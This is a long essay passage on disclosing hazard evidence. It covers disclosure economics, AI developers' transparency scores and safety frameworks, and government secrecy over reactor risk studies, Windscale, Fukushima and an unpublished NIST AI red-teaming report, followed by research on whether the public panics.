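4. Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. A company that finds the dangerous kind can keep quiet and pass as untested. Buyers partly allow for this and expect $5.71 of harm from silent companies, which each make 12.9 cents.
5. A company that tests makes 34.6 cents on average, or 21.8 cents more than if it hadn't tested. Companies that can test for 20 cents now do so, and when they find the safer kind they announce it.

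After subtracting harm and testing costs, the total benefit is 15 cents per potential customer with the duty to disclose and 16.3 cents without it.

The gain is small, and it comes entirely from the disclosure of good news. Under the voluntary rule, companies that find the dangerous kind never reveal it. Their customers pay $1.29 for a product that is worth $7 to them but does them $6 of harm, so each loses 29 cents. With a catastrophic hazard, people most need the bad news. The result also depends on the example's numbers. If the safer kind is 80% likely instead of 25%, the same companies test under either rule, and the duty to disclose does better, at 79 cents to 70. Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a simple way to describe when each rule is better.

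In their model, a company chooses how carefully to make its product before it learns the test results, so it can't use a test to fix anything. This leaves out a point in favour of voluntary disclosure. Real managers who discover that a filter fails might quietly replace it, and the neighbours would be safer even if they never heard about it. If a duty to disclose had put the managers off doing the study, nobody would have found the fault.

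But companies may avoid looking for risks even when no law requires them to disclose what they find. In "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products" (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that liability can reward manufacturers for not testing their products. Someone who sues over an illness has to prove that a particular chemical caused it. If the manufacturer never tested the chemical, that proof often doesn't exist, and a manufacturer that does test may produce evidence for the plaintiff. Wagner wanted courts to require manufacturers that had skipped basic tests to prove that their products did not cause the illness.

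The law can also require the tests. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control what companies find out, it should make them disclose the results, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Manufacturers must also test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke is poisonous. Regulators of a new technology know even less about which tests to require, and a developer could pass all of them while avoiding questions they don't cover.

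This is a good reason for regulators to update the list often and let outsiders look for hazards that aren't on it. It is a weaker reason to leave testing to developers, because tests based on an incomplete list would still find some dangers. Compulsory tests would also help voluntary disclosure work. If buyers knew that every laboratory had to do the containment study, a laboratory that withheld its results could no longer pass as one that had never done the study.

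### What AI companies have volunteered

AI offers a partial test of the position, because for several years companies could mostly decide what to publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure about their main model and how they built and sold it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

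The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Companies earned 40% of the available points for disclosures about capabilities and 32% for disclosures about risks. These averages understate the difference because nobody earned one of the four capability points, which was for revealing how far a model's training data overlapped with its tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests when they released their models, but only four published risk tests at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. IBM was the only company to give enough detail for an outsider to repeat its risk tests.

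If unraveling worked well here, the other nine companies would have published their risk results to avoid looking dangerous. Perhaps customers assumed that some of them hadn't done any tests, as in Dye's case, or didn't much care about the results, since someone who uses a chatbot to write emails is no more likely than anyone else to die in an attack planned with its help. Wan and colleagues suggest more simply that good capability results sell products, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

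The three companies with the highest overall scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. That fits the idea that well-informed customers can get suppliers to disclose information, although a bank choosing a model may ask more about data protection than about pathogen risks.

The average was 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same, so the fall isn't good evidence that companies became more secretive. The drop in participation is more worrying. Only seven companies agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 14 the year before, and one that declined said its team was too busy. But asking companies to disclose more seems to help. Eight of the 13 companies now say how they protect their models from theft, and some disclosed this only because of the index.

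The frameworks promised in Seoul provide a second test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve that companies had published. Six other companies had promised a framework but not published one. The graders scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

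This was a deliberately demanding standard for a young industry, but some of the results are harder to excuse. No company published figures for the probability or severity of the dangers it had identified, so none had disclosed anything like the laboratory's 1 in 1,000. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, but a company could publish a wide range and explain it.

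A developer may also fail to follow a good framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its tests, although the company's framework committed it to sharing the results. An earlier draft of that framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model was released, left the specific limits out.

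A newer set of grades, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence gathered up to early June. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its criteria may be stricter than others would choose, but its ranking of these five companies is close to the earlier ones.

| Company | Points for disclosing risks (Wan and colleagues) | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) |
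|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 of 5 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 3 of 5 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1 of 5 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 1 of 5 | 21% | C- |
| xAI | 0 of 5 | 16% | D |

The Future of Life Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger limit. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. This is a serious problem for the view that the market will reward caution, because these companies seem to have expected to lose business by being cautious.

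Customers can penalise a company for weakening a promise only if they notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks and compared each change with the company's account of what it had changed. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' accounts omitted 30% of significant changes and mentioned others without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Together, these made up 64% of significant changes. By this stricter count, companies failed to announce clearly 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

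These figures are less certain than they look because an AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed only about a third of it, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's own frameworks were among those in the study. The companies hadn't hidden the new texts, so a patient reader with a copy of the old version could have found every change.

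Some companies make it much easier than others to track changes to their frameworks. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision of its main framework since version 2.2, showing every change, whereas xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes.

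## Why governments have withheld hazard evidence

Officials can claim that disclosure would help an enemy when their real motive is to protect a programme from opposition by voters, so anyone judging a particular case needs a way to tell the two motives apart.

### A test for motives

Three questions help to separate fear of an enemy from fear of the public.

1. Did the adversary already have the information, or could it easily get it? If so, secrecy protected very little.
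2. Whom did the officials consult? People worried about an enemy usually ask intelligence officers or weapons designers. People worried about public opposition are more likely to ask the industry.
3. What reasons did the officials write down at the time, especially to one another?

No single answer is decisive. Suppose a government classifies the pathogen laboratory's study, and an outsider thinks officials are equally likely to have feared the public or an enemy. The outsider then learns that officials consulted vaccine companies but no security agency. If officials who fear the public do this 60% of the time and officials who fear an enemy do it 15% of the time, the odds that they feared the public rise to 4 to 1. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence, such as a memo about protests, would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

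Officials' written reasons for withholding evidence need careful interpretation, because officials know that someone may read their files later. An official who cites national security in a memo may be sincere or may be making an excuse. An admission that they feared critics is better evidence, since they had little reason to invent it.

Officials may fear the public's reaction to hazard evidence because they think people will hurt themselves in a panic, which is at least a concern for the public's welfare, or because they think people will stop the programme.

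### The reactor figures that the government published

The most detailed record of a decision to withhold comes from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Walker (1992) reconstructed the decision from the agency's internal files in *Containing the Atom*. He was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, so he had no obvious motive to make the agency look bad.

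While Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act on reactor insurance in 1957, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much harm it could do. The AEC gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory. In the worst case its scientists described, an accident would kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. They called the chance of a major accident "exceedingly low" and guessed that it was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for each reactor. They stressed that this guess had no statistical basis, because too few reactors had run for long enough.

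The AEC released this study, known as WASH-740, and Congress passed the law with little debate. But critics of nuclear power quoted the figures for years, and *Time* magazine later judged that they had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes an AEC chairman of the 1970s who called the study an "albatross around our necks". AEC officials therefore had reason to worry that publishing a second set of figures would endanger their programme.

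### The update of 1964 and 1965

By 1964 a coalition of coal producers, railroads and the miners' union was attacking federal support for nuclear power. Its allies in Congress asked why taxpayers had to insure reactors that the AEC called safe. At a hearing on the insurance law, Congressman Chet Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before requesting an extension, and Commissioner James Ramey said it would.

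Brookhaven agreed in July to do the technical work and hoped to finish within three months. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired the steering committee. At their first meeting, in August, the members agreed to be as objective as possible. They wanted to avoid both excessive pessimism, which could cause "great difficulties in gaining public acceptance of nuclear energy", and excessive optimism, which would look like a whitewash. Some of them expected better results than in 1957, because engineers had learned a lot about reactors since then.

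The results were worse than in the 1957 study, mainly because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. The earlier study had assumed a plant producing between 100 and 200 megawatts of electricity, and utilities were now building plants of more than 500. The Brookhaven team, led by the engineer Kenneth Downes, also refused to assume that safety systems would work, since its job was to describe the worst accident that nobody could prove impossible. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team soon decided to leave out casualties because the numbers were uncertain and would cause an emotional reaction.

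At a meeting on December 16, Downes described the new worst case, in which the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor melts, the safeguards fail, and a large hole opens in the containment building. Radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. The Brookhaven scientists indicated that the upper limit of the consequences would be 40 to 100 times higher than estimated in 1957. They later projected $17 billion in damage and significant contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres.

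These figures are hard to reconcile. The damage estimate is about 2.4 times the 1957 estimate, while the estimate of 45,000 deaths is about 13 times the earlier one. Walker does not explain what the larger multiple measured.

### One in 500 or one in a billion

Beck hoped that a very low probability of catastrophe would offset the frightening damage one could cause. He hired the Planning Research Corporation, which examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation. Its analysts were 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

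The figure sounds alarming mostly because reactors had a short operating record. If each reactor's yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 500. A perfectly safe reactor design with the same record would have got the same upper bound. The analysts thought the real chance was lower but didn't have the data to show it.

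They also offered estimates based on expert judgment, from which Beck took a figure of perhaps 1 in a billion. That is 2 million times lower than the other figure, 1 in 500. If every catastrophe cost $17 billion, the expected damage from one reactor would be $34 million a year at 1 in 500 and $17 a year at 1 in a billion.

According to Wellock, the AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless. At an annual risk of 1 in 500 per reactor, a country with 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. Even the most pessimistic of the judgment-based estimates implied that a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had one major accident.

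### What the AEC asked the industry and told Congress

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) needed to show that a terrible accident was possible to justify the insurance law, but it did not want the public to think about one. Assuming a milder accident would have undermined the case for the law. If the safety systems worked as designed, so little radioactivity would escape that nobody would need government insurance, and the coal lobby would say so.

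Beck suggested two reports. The first, a summary of fifteen to twenty pages, would reveal that the consequences were worse than estimated in 1957 but give no numbers. The second would give the details but not mention insurance. Beck intended to publish both and denied that he wanted to hide anything, but his plan would have delayed the details by some months.

In January 1965 Beck took the drafts to a safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's association. He asked whether they missed any important data and whether the AEC should publish the results in full or in summary. The committee preferred that the AEC publish a few bland phrases. Beck doubted that this would work, because too many people knew how much research Brookhaven had done. The committee's chairman, Harold Vann, then suggested that other experts reassess the drafts while the AEC told Congress that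 the update was unfinished. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society in February, many delegates wanted the AEC to abandon the study because people had so often quoted the 1957 report out of context.

The five commissioners who ran the AEC heard about the problem only on March 17, and most leaned towards Vann's suggestion. John Palfrey, a commissioner and lawyer, objected eight days later. The AEC was considering whether to allow reactors near large cities, and it was also asking the government to keep insuring reactors. Palfrey wrote that doing both amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations, but not small enough" for the companies to bear. If the AEC also avoided publishing the Brookhaven work, he added, "we will look still worse".

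He lost the argument. On June 18 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter after showing Holifield a draft. Seaborg wrote that major accidents were even less likely than the AEC had thought in 1957, that the damage could be "substantially more", and that both points strengthened the case for extending the law. The letter included neither the $17 billion estimate nor the bound of 1 in 500. Walker considers it an accurate, if delicate, summary of the study's conclusions. That seems generous, since the claim about likelihood rested on expert judgment, and the AEC's only statistical estimate was far less comforting. Congress extended the law later that year.

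Ramey had meanwhile persuaded the editors of *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, to print nothing about the study. In August David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy of the study, which Palfrey had mentioned in a speech the previous December. Palfrey sent Seaborg's letter instead, and when Pesonen pressed him, he replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Palfrey knew what Pesonen was asking for and meant to mislead him, though the reply was defensible on a very literal reading because the AEC had stopped work before producing a final version. In October Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study, and the agency repeated Palfrey's answer to anyone who asked.

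The AEC later turned down other requests, including one from Senator Mike Gravel, though it promised him a new study. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says the Union of Concerned Scientists forced the update's release with a freedom of information request in 1973, eight years after Seaborg's letter.

### What the AEC was afraid of

An enemy could have learned very little from disclosure. The whole US civilian reactor programme had been unclassified for many years, as Primack and von Hippel note in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter of their 1974 book on scientists in politics. The 1957 study was already public, and any physicist could work out that a larger reactor would release more radioactive material in an accident.

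The AEC consulted manufacturers and utilities about publication, and no defence or intelligence official appears in Walker's account of the decision. Stanley Szawlewicz, who worked in the division that developed reactors, warned colleagues in writing that "reactor siting antagonists, including the coal lobby" would ignore any assurance that the worst case was not credible. In the spring of 1965 the AEC reached an informal truce with the coal interests, agreeing to stop criticising coal for air pollution if they stopped attacking reactors over safety. Whether the AEC made this deal because of the study is unclear.

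The officials first planned a public report, which some of them expected to be reassuring, and they became less open as the results got worse. This timing also makes it doubtful that they withheld the results to avoid helping the Soviet Union, since that reason would have applied to good results too.

Although the officials had a respectable argument that a worst case without a reliable probability misleads people, the AEC had published one in 1957 with the uncertainty explained. It could have done so again, adding the bound of 1 in 500 and a paragraph on why that bound was so weak. The secrecy also fails Kant's publicity test, because the AEC could not have openly announced a policy of withholding any figure that would help its critics.

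Walker thinks that the AEC's fear was understandable and that suppression was "probably inevitable", but he calls the decision unfortunate, ill-advised and inept. Too many people knew about the study for it to stay secret, and the AEC had shown the drafts to the industry while hiding them from the public. In his view, the agency's commitment to nuclear power had compromised its work as a regulator. He adds that scientists and engineers lost little, because the update contained no important new insight into reactor safety. Congress arguably lost more, because it was deciding who should pay for an accident without the damage estimate that Holifield had asked for.

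The AEC continued to withhold safety evidence after the study. At public hearings in 1972, Milton Shaw, the head of AEC reactor development, conceded that his office censored safety reports from a government laboratory in Idaho. He said that reports should contain facts and not speculation. Curtis Haire, who managed the safety programme there, testified that he thought Shaw's office wanted to avoid spending time on the public's questions about nuclear safety. In *The cult of the atom*, Ford uses documents from hundreds of information requests to argue that senior AEC officials regularly suppressed warnings from their own scientists. Ford was not neutral, since he had cross-examined Shaw at those hearings on behalf of the AEC's opponents, but much of his evidence came from the agency's own files.

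### Windscale

On October 10, 1957, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs. Officials could not hide the accident, because they had to stop farmers over a wide area from selling milk, but they withheld the full account of its causes.

Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people and reported on October 26, according to a summary published with the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. On November 8 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that he was anxious to provide "the fullest possible information", as Hansard (1957) records. He then presented a less technical version of the report, which Penney's committee had also prepared.

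The British government opened its papers on the Windscale fire in January 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times article *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, they showed that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had ordered the report on the fire rewritten after members of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, raised concerns about the findings. He told his Cabinet that publishing the original would not be in the public interest, and officials tried to recover every copy.

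Security is a more plausible motive here than in the AEC's case, because the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Macmillan said that complete openness would jeopardise national security, according to the environmental group Bellona. British officials gave information from the original inquiry to an American atomic energy team, but they could still have wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union.

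Macmillan's private reasons for withholding the Windscale accident report suggest that he mostly wanted to avoid embarrassment. According to Learning on Screen's catalogue entry for the news broadcast *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), he acted on warnings that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. In his diary, he worried that publication might turn the US Congress against sharing nuclear information with Britain, which he badly wanted. This was a defence motive of a sort, but he was trying to look competent to an ally, and telling the British public the truth would have made that harder.

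In January 1988 a minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that the newly released papers contained nothing about the causes or effects of the 1957 fire that was not already public (Hansard (1988)). But some of that information had come out only during the thirty years the papers were secret, so his statement does not show that the secrecy was harmless. Officials took 25 years to publish an estimate of the health effects, according to Bellona, which puts them at 32 deaths and at least 260 cases of cancer.

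### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, the head of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, to describe the worst that could happen. In a fifteen-page report that reached Kan on March 25, Kondo wrote that if the plant went completely out of control, everyone within 250 kilometres might have to leave, including the 35 million people of greater Tokyo.

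A small group of senior officials saw the report, and the government then kept it secret. Until the end of December, officials treated it as Kondo's personal document so that they could deny its existence, according to The Japan Times' *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (2012). An Associated Press story in The Korea Times, *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario* (2012), attributed the secrecy to fear of widespread panic. The secrecy seems to have been deliberate. Common Dreams' *Japanese govt kept secret worst case scenario post Fukushima* (2012) relays a government source's account that the report's arrival led to a discussion about keeping its existence secret. Yet when a reporter asked Kan how he would explain the crisis to other leaders at that year's G8 summit, he replied that he had "never hidden any information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese officials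 kept nuclear report on evacuations secret* (2012).

Kondo defended the secrecy. In The Japan Times' *Crisis never came close to scenario meriting Tokyo evacuation* (2012), he called his scenario "total fiction" and said he had written it to work out how to prevent such an escalation. Even if the worst had begun, he said in Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy*, the authorities would have had a week or two to widen the evacuation. This is a good reason not to evacuate Tokyo in March, since evacuations can kill people too, but a poor one for planning to deny that the document existed. The danger of a sudden panic had probably faded months before the government acknowledged the scenario, though a defender could point out that it did so soon after declaring the reactors stable in mid-December.

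Officials also held back forecasts that people near the plant could have used immediately. A government computer system called SPEEDI predicted where the wind would carry radioactive material. Its operators had no measurements of how much was escaping, so they could forecast the direction of the plume but not the dose. The science ministry gave the forecasts to the US military on March 14, but the government published nothing from the system until March 23. By then many residents of Namie had fled to a district under the plume and spent several days there.

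Officials first said the forecasts were unreliable without data on the release. Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the crisis, later admitted they had also feared a panic. Confusion probably mattered too, because staff in the prime minister's building received forecasts but failed to pass them on to Kan. The test for motives applies only if somebody decided to withhold the evidence, and in a disaster some of it may get lost.

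On March 12 a spokesman for the nuclear regulator said that a meltdown might be under way, and the agency soon replaced him. Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the plant, did not confirm the first meltdown until two months later, on May 12. In 2016 a panel the company had appointed found that the company's president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown", apparently because he believed the prime minister's office wanted this. Kan and his chief spokesman denied giving any such order, and the panel had not interviewed them, so it remains uncertain how much of the delay the government caused.

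The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Officials feared evacuation of Tokyo after 2011 tsunami* reports that an independent inquiry found Japanese officials had privately feared a "devil's chain reaction" while assuring the public that everything was under control. The scenario and the forecasts would have been of little use to an enemy. The officials were afraid that their own citizens would flee, whereas the AEC had expected the public to object.

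### The unpublished AI report

In October 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, helped run a *red-teaming* exercise, in which researchers deliberately attack AI systems to find their faults. WIRED reported the following August that in two days they had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Most of the examples, such as leaking personal data or producing misinformation, are far from catastrophic. But the exercise also exposed gaps in the government's guidance for testing AI, and developers of more dangerous systems could have learned from these gaps.

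NIST never published the organisers' report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant hinted at the same explanation in a short note about the exercise, *unofficial publication* (2025), by pointing out that the report was due in January 2025. The date is consistent with that explanation, but it isn't independent evidence of anyone's motive.

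A list of working attacks could help someone misuse the systems, so NIST might have had a security reason to remove some details, but none of the sources mentions one. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, and no internal memo has become public, so the third question in the test is still unanswered. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government was not the whole explanation.

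The new administration might not have objected to most of the report. Its AI action plan of July 2025 called for much the same kind of testing, although it also directed NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its guidance. NIST has continued to publish other work on AI testing. In November 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) described a separate trial of seven applications from five organisations, and in September 2026 NIST issued a manual for planning such evaluations.

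If WIRED's sources are right, the officials feared neither an enemy nor the public. They feared their next boss.

### The cases compared

| Evidence | Reason given at the time | Reason in documents or insiders' accounts | Time to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC reactor update | That no new report existed | Critics and the coal lobby would use the figures | About 8 years |
| Penney report on Windscale | That the public had a less technical version | Public confidence, and the US Congress's opinion of Britain | 30 years |
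| Fukushima worst-case scenario | None, since officials wanted to be able to deny that it existed | Fear of panic | About 9 months |
| Fukushima plume forecasts | Unreliable without data on the release | Fear of panic, and confusion | 12 days for the first forecast |
| Fukushima meltdowns | Too little information to be sure | The company president's order to avoid the word | About 2 months |
| NIST red-teaming report | None | Fear of conflict with the incoming administration | Still unpublished in September 2025 |

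The evidence for the third column is uneven. It consists of memos and minutes for the AEC, but for the Fukushima scenario and the NIST report it comes from unnamed officials who talked to journalists.

Fear of helping an enemy was probably not the main reason for secrecy in any of the four cases, though it may have played some part at Windscale. These cases do not show that governments rarely withhold hazard evidence for security, since they became well known partly because the secrecy looked bad. Fermi's decision to keep his graphite results from German scientists during the war is a clear example of withholding evidence for security.

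Publicly known cases may overstate how often governments withhold hazard evidence to avoid opposition. Suppose governments withhold 100 pieces of evidence, 80 for security and 20 to avoid opposition. Security secrets tend to stay secret, so perhaps 5% of the first group become public along with the reasons for withholding them. Journalists and campaigners work hard to expose the second group, so perhaps half of those do. The public would then know of four security cases and ten opposition cases, so fear of opposition would account for 71% of the known cases but only 20% of all cases.

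Three of the four cases are also about nuclear reactors, and all four come from democracies, where archives, courts and reporters eventually make such documents public. The cases also don't show what publication would have changed. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act without seeing the $17 billion estimate, and it might well have done the same after reading it.

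## How people react to evidence of catastrophe

Japanese officials held back the Fukushima forecasts partly because they feared panic, and other officials have given the same reason for keeping quiet about other dangers. That is a good reason only if people do behave badly when they learn of a deadly hazard. Sociologists have studied how people react since the early 1950s, mostly in fires, floods, earthquakes and bombed cities.

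### What counts as panic

According to *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001), scholars have used the word "panic" in two main ways. In the older sense, it means extreme and groundless fear. In the other, it means flight in which people abandon even their strongest social norms, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. A frightened man who walks down the stairs and holds the door for a neighbour has not panicked in the second sense.

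Flight of this kind seems to need unusual circumstances. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four that must usually occur together: people believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out are closing fast, running looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People who know they can't escape, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic.

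Neighbours who hear that the pathogen laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release each year meet none of these conditions, because they have open roads and plenty of time. They might still leave in large numbers or demand that the laboratory close. Officials often seem to mean something like this when they talk about panic, so research on panicked flight addresses only part of their worry.

### How rare it is

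E. L. Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center, told the sociologist Lee Clarke that he would be "hard pressed" to find more than a few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies. Clarke's *Panic* (2002) gives several examples of people behaving well, including during a 1977 fire that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. Most of the about 1,200 people in the room with the largest crowd queued calmly at two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once the smoke came in, but Clarke thinks panic probably killed nobody. He argues that more people would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

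Later research broadly agrees. Mawson (2005) found that mass panic is uncommon and that people in danger tend to move towards familiar people and places. Aguirre's review *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (2025) also concluded that panicked flight is rare in disasters and that people leaving burning buildings mostly act sensibly and help one another.

The evidence is more limited than "nearly 700 studies" suggests. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters as a whole, so there are no statistics on how often panic occurs. Much of the fieldwork comes from one research centre, and most of it deals with people who could see the fire or feel the ground shake, whereas hazard evidence is usually a number about something that hasn't happened.

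A Swedish radio programme presented a fictitious accident at a nuclear plant as news, with radioactive clouds drifting over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic, which journalists had more or less invented. Researchers then surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled. Because so few listeners believed the story, the study is weak evidence about how people react to warnings they do believe.

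### Elite panic

Officials keep expecting the public to panic, though it rarely does. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed three relationships between elites and panic: elites may fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. Other writers have since used *elite panic* loosely for all three.

The first has the clearest link to withholding information. Clarke reports that during the Three Mile Island accident, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". Popular culture may encourage this habit. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces it through decades of disaster films, beginning with one from 1950 in which the hero tries to stop a catastrophe in New Orleans without letting the citizens find out.

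Calling a disaster a panic can also shift blame from the people who ran the venue to the people who died. In 2001 about 130 people died in a "stampede" at a football ground in Ghana, where the police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 and the exits were locked.

Clarke and Chess drew on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, but they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". That seems right, because they offer examples rather than a count of how often elites panic. The term "elite panic" also covers two different faults, panicking and misjudging how the public will behave, and an official can misjudge the public while staying calm.

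### Three Mile Island

The best evidence for the officials' fear comes from Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Two days later, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. If no one else had left, about 3,400 people would have gone, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. *TMI-2*, a chronology by the local watchdog group TMIA, puts the number advised to leave at 5,000.

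That summer, the researcher Cynthia Flynn and her team telephoned about 1,500 households within 55 miles of the plant for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. She estimated that 144,000 people had left, or 39% of everyone living within 15 miles. This was 29 to 42 times the number advised to go. Those who left travelled 100 miles on average. NIRS puts the total as high as 200,000, presumably because people living further out left as well. Researchers call the departure of people not covered by the official advice an *evacuation shadow*.

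A limited warning set off a huge departure. Families packed and drove away, and most of them stayed with friends or relatives, so this wasn't panic in Quarantelli's sense. But the officials' prediction didn't depend on parents abandoning their children, and anyone who plans to announce a hazard has to expect that another limited warning could have the same effect.

It is harder to say what made people leave, because residents had heard much more than the governor's warning. The company had at first played down the accident, and a state official told reporters that it had given "you and us conflicting information". On the morning of March 30, federal officials recommended an evacuation after misinterpreting a radiation reading. The governor told people within ten miles to stay indoors, and about two hours later he advised mothers and small children to leave. The next day, residents heard reports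 that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, a fear based on an error by the regulator's staff.

Flynn asked evacuees why they had left, and they could give more than one reason. About 91% said the situation seemed dangerous, 83% said the information was confusing, and 76% said they wanted to avoid a forced evacuation later. Most people gave both of the first two reasons, so the survey can't show how many would have stayed if the company and the government had given one clear account from the start, and any estimate would be little more than a guess.

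The people who left were right that the reactor was in worse shape than the company had admitted. Engineers found years later that about half the core had melted. But very little radiation escaped, so those who left had been in less danger than they feared.

The evacuation probably killed few people. If the 144,000 who left travelled three to a car, 100 miles each way, their cars covered 9.6 million miles. American roads in 1979 had about 3.3 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, which implies 0.3 deaths, or one for every 450,000 people who left. The earlier example of the pathogen laboratory assumed one death for every 10,000. At the lower rate, a week-long evacuation of all 100,000 neighbours would cause about 0.2 road deaths and save about two lives. But that rate excludes deaths from interrupted medical care, which is what killed people at Fukushima.

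### The deaths after Fukushima

In March 2011, as the Fukushima reactors failed, the Japanese government issued three evacuation orders in less than a day, each covering a larger area than the last. Researchers and officials have estimated the harm from the evacuation in at least three ways.

- Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues counted deaths among hospital and nursing-home patients. In "Loss of Life after Evacuation", published in *The Lancet* in 2012, they reported that more than 50 had died during or soon after the move, probably from cold, dehydration and worsening illness.
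- Shuhei Nomura and colleagues compared death rates before and after the disaster among 715 residents of five nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma. In a 2013 paper in *PLOS ONE*, they found that the rate had risen to 2.7 times its earlier level.
- Local panels decide which later deaths count as "disaster-related" when families apply for condolence money. They have recognised more than 2,300 in Fukushima prefecture, compared with about 1,600 people whom the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly.

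The third figure is most often quoted as the toll of the evacuation, but it is the least suited to that use. It includes some deaths that had more to do with the earthquake or with damaged hospitals, panels may have used different standards, and families had a financial reason to apply. Nomura's comparison is better controlled but can't fully separate the effects of the move from those of everything else that changed that month. It also found large differences between homes, from no detectable increase in deaths to a nearly threefold increase, which suggests that better care and planning could have prevented many of the deaths.

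Radiation has so far done much less measurable harm. The United Nations committee that studies it has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. This suggests that frail patients should have stayed until someone had arranged transport, staff and a destination. It doesn't prove that there should have been no evacuation, because officials didn't know in March 2011 how much radiation would escape.

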